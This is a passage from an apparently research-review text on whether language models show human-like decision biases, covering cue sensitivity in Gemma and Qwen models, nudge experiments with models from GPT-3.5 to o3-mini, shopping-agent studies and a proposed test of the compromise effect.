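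Greater decisiveness cannot explain the Gemma trend. The researchers ran these models at a temperature of 0, so each model always picked the option with the higher logit, and multiplying every logit by five would not change any choice. The size of the effect depends on how many product pairs are close enough to a tie for a cue to reverse the choice.

Decisiveness would matter if the models answered at a temperature of 1. In choices without a cue, the logits of the largest Gemma model varied about five times as much as those of the smallest Qwen model. The two values of b in the example above differ by the same ratio, so real models could plausibly differ this much.

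Sun and colleagues also found that cues had less effect when a model already had a strong preference, even when they measured the effect in logits. Converting shares to log odds may therefore not fully correct for unequal starting shares, so it is safer to begin with options the model chooses about equally often.

Reasoning before answering did not reduce the effect of the cues. When the four Qwen 3 models could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the effect stayed about the same in two and grew significantly in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The researchers also raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6, so these changes may not be due to reasoning alone. The increases also make the frontier result harder to interpret, because GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned before every answer, while the models that showed a weaker effect did not.

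These results provide little direct evidence about the compromise effect, because each question had only two options and neither could become the middle one. The cues also gave the model useful information about the shopper. Someone who describes a purchase as a treat may well want the better product, whereas adding a third job applicant gives the model no information about what the recruiter wants. A model that responds strongly to the cues may simply understand the request better, which Sun and colleagues suggest could explain why the frontier models were so sensitive.

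The same products could work for a compromise test, since each already comes in five versions. A model could choose between the economy and midrange versions, then choose again with the luxury version added.

### Nudges in older and reasoning models

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that steers people towards one of them without removing the others. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, tested eight models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. Their results show no steady increase in sensitivity to nudges from older models to newer ones.

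The models played a game in which baskets contain different numbers of several prizes. A player can pay to uncover the contents before choosing a basket. One version offered a default basket that the player could accept at once. People ended up with this basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, went from 33% to 99%. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku reached 100%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to the human rate of 88%.

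A strong response to a nudge is not always a mistake. Accepting the default was usually a good decision here, because it was the basket with the most prizes in total. When offered the default, o3-mini earned about 180 points on average and people earned 175, while perfect play would have earned 184.

In another version, the game suggested a randomly picked basket before the player chose. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time and earned less than people did. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, o3-mini switched only 15% of the time, compared with 34% for people. This reasoning model was therefore more sensitive than people to the early suggestion but less sensitive to the late one. Asking models to reason step by step did not remove their sensitivity to nudges.

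PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports on a test of 14 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, in the same kind of game. The finding in its title compares models with people, and it could hold even if newer models were no more susceptible than older ones.

Shopping agents, models that browse and buy for a user, also differ widely. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), every model responded more to changes in price, rating, listing order and nudges than people did, whose choices shifted by about 7 percentage points on average. The effect of listing order varied between models in size and direction, and some models chose almost entirely by position.

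*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) predicts that more reasoning will make agents less sensitive to nudges that work automatically and more sensitive to those that work through reflection. If Simonson is right that people turn to the middle option after failing to find a clear favourite, the compromise effect may also work through reflection, and reasoning models would then show it more strongly. But reasoning could also weaken the effect, if it leads a model to conclude that the two original candidates are equally good and that the third changes nothing.

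### Capability, training or measurement

As of December 2026, no published test of the compromise effect seems to cover the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models. The abstract by Xie and colleagues does not compare older and newer GPT models. Any answer about newer models therefore depends on the two-model comparison and on evidence about other effects.

If the effect grows with capability, it should increase with size and generation in every model family. The results on Bini and colleagues' preference questions fit this pattern best, and the frontier models' strong response to shopping cues also fits. The Qwen 3 results do not, because the larger models in that family were less sensitive to the cues. The nudge results do not fit well either, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, accepted the default nearly every time. Capability may still increase the compromise effect in particular, but there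 is little evidence for this.

If the effect depends on how developers train each model, it could rise in one family and fall in another. This explanation fits the indirect evidence best overall, including the opposite trends in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 and the large differences in loss aversion between models of the same generation. But almost any mixture of results would fit it. To test it, researchers would have to specify which part of training matters, such as tuning on human judgements, and predict what changing that part would do.

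The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could come from how the effect was measured, even if both models have the same pull towards the middle. This is the simplest explanation of the hiring result, given how extreme GPT-4's probabilities were, though nobody has tested it. It cannot explain the Gemma trend, which appeared at a temperature of 0.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by giving the nurses and mirrored decoys to several sizes and generations of models from at least two families, and measuring each model's pull towards the middle in both years of experience and choice shares. If capability drives the effect, the pull in years should grow in every family. If training drives it, the pull should grow in some families and shrink in others. If the effect only appears to grow because newer models are more decisive, they should show larger changes in share but the same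 pull in years.
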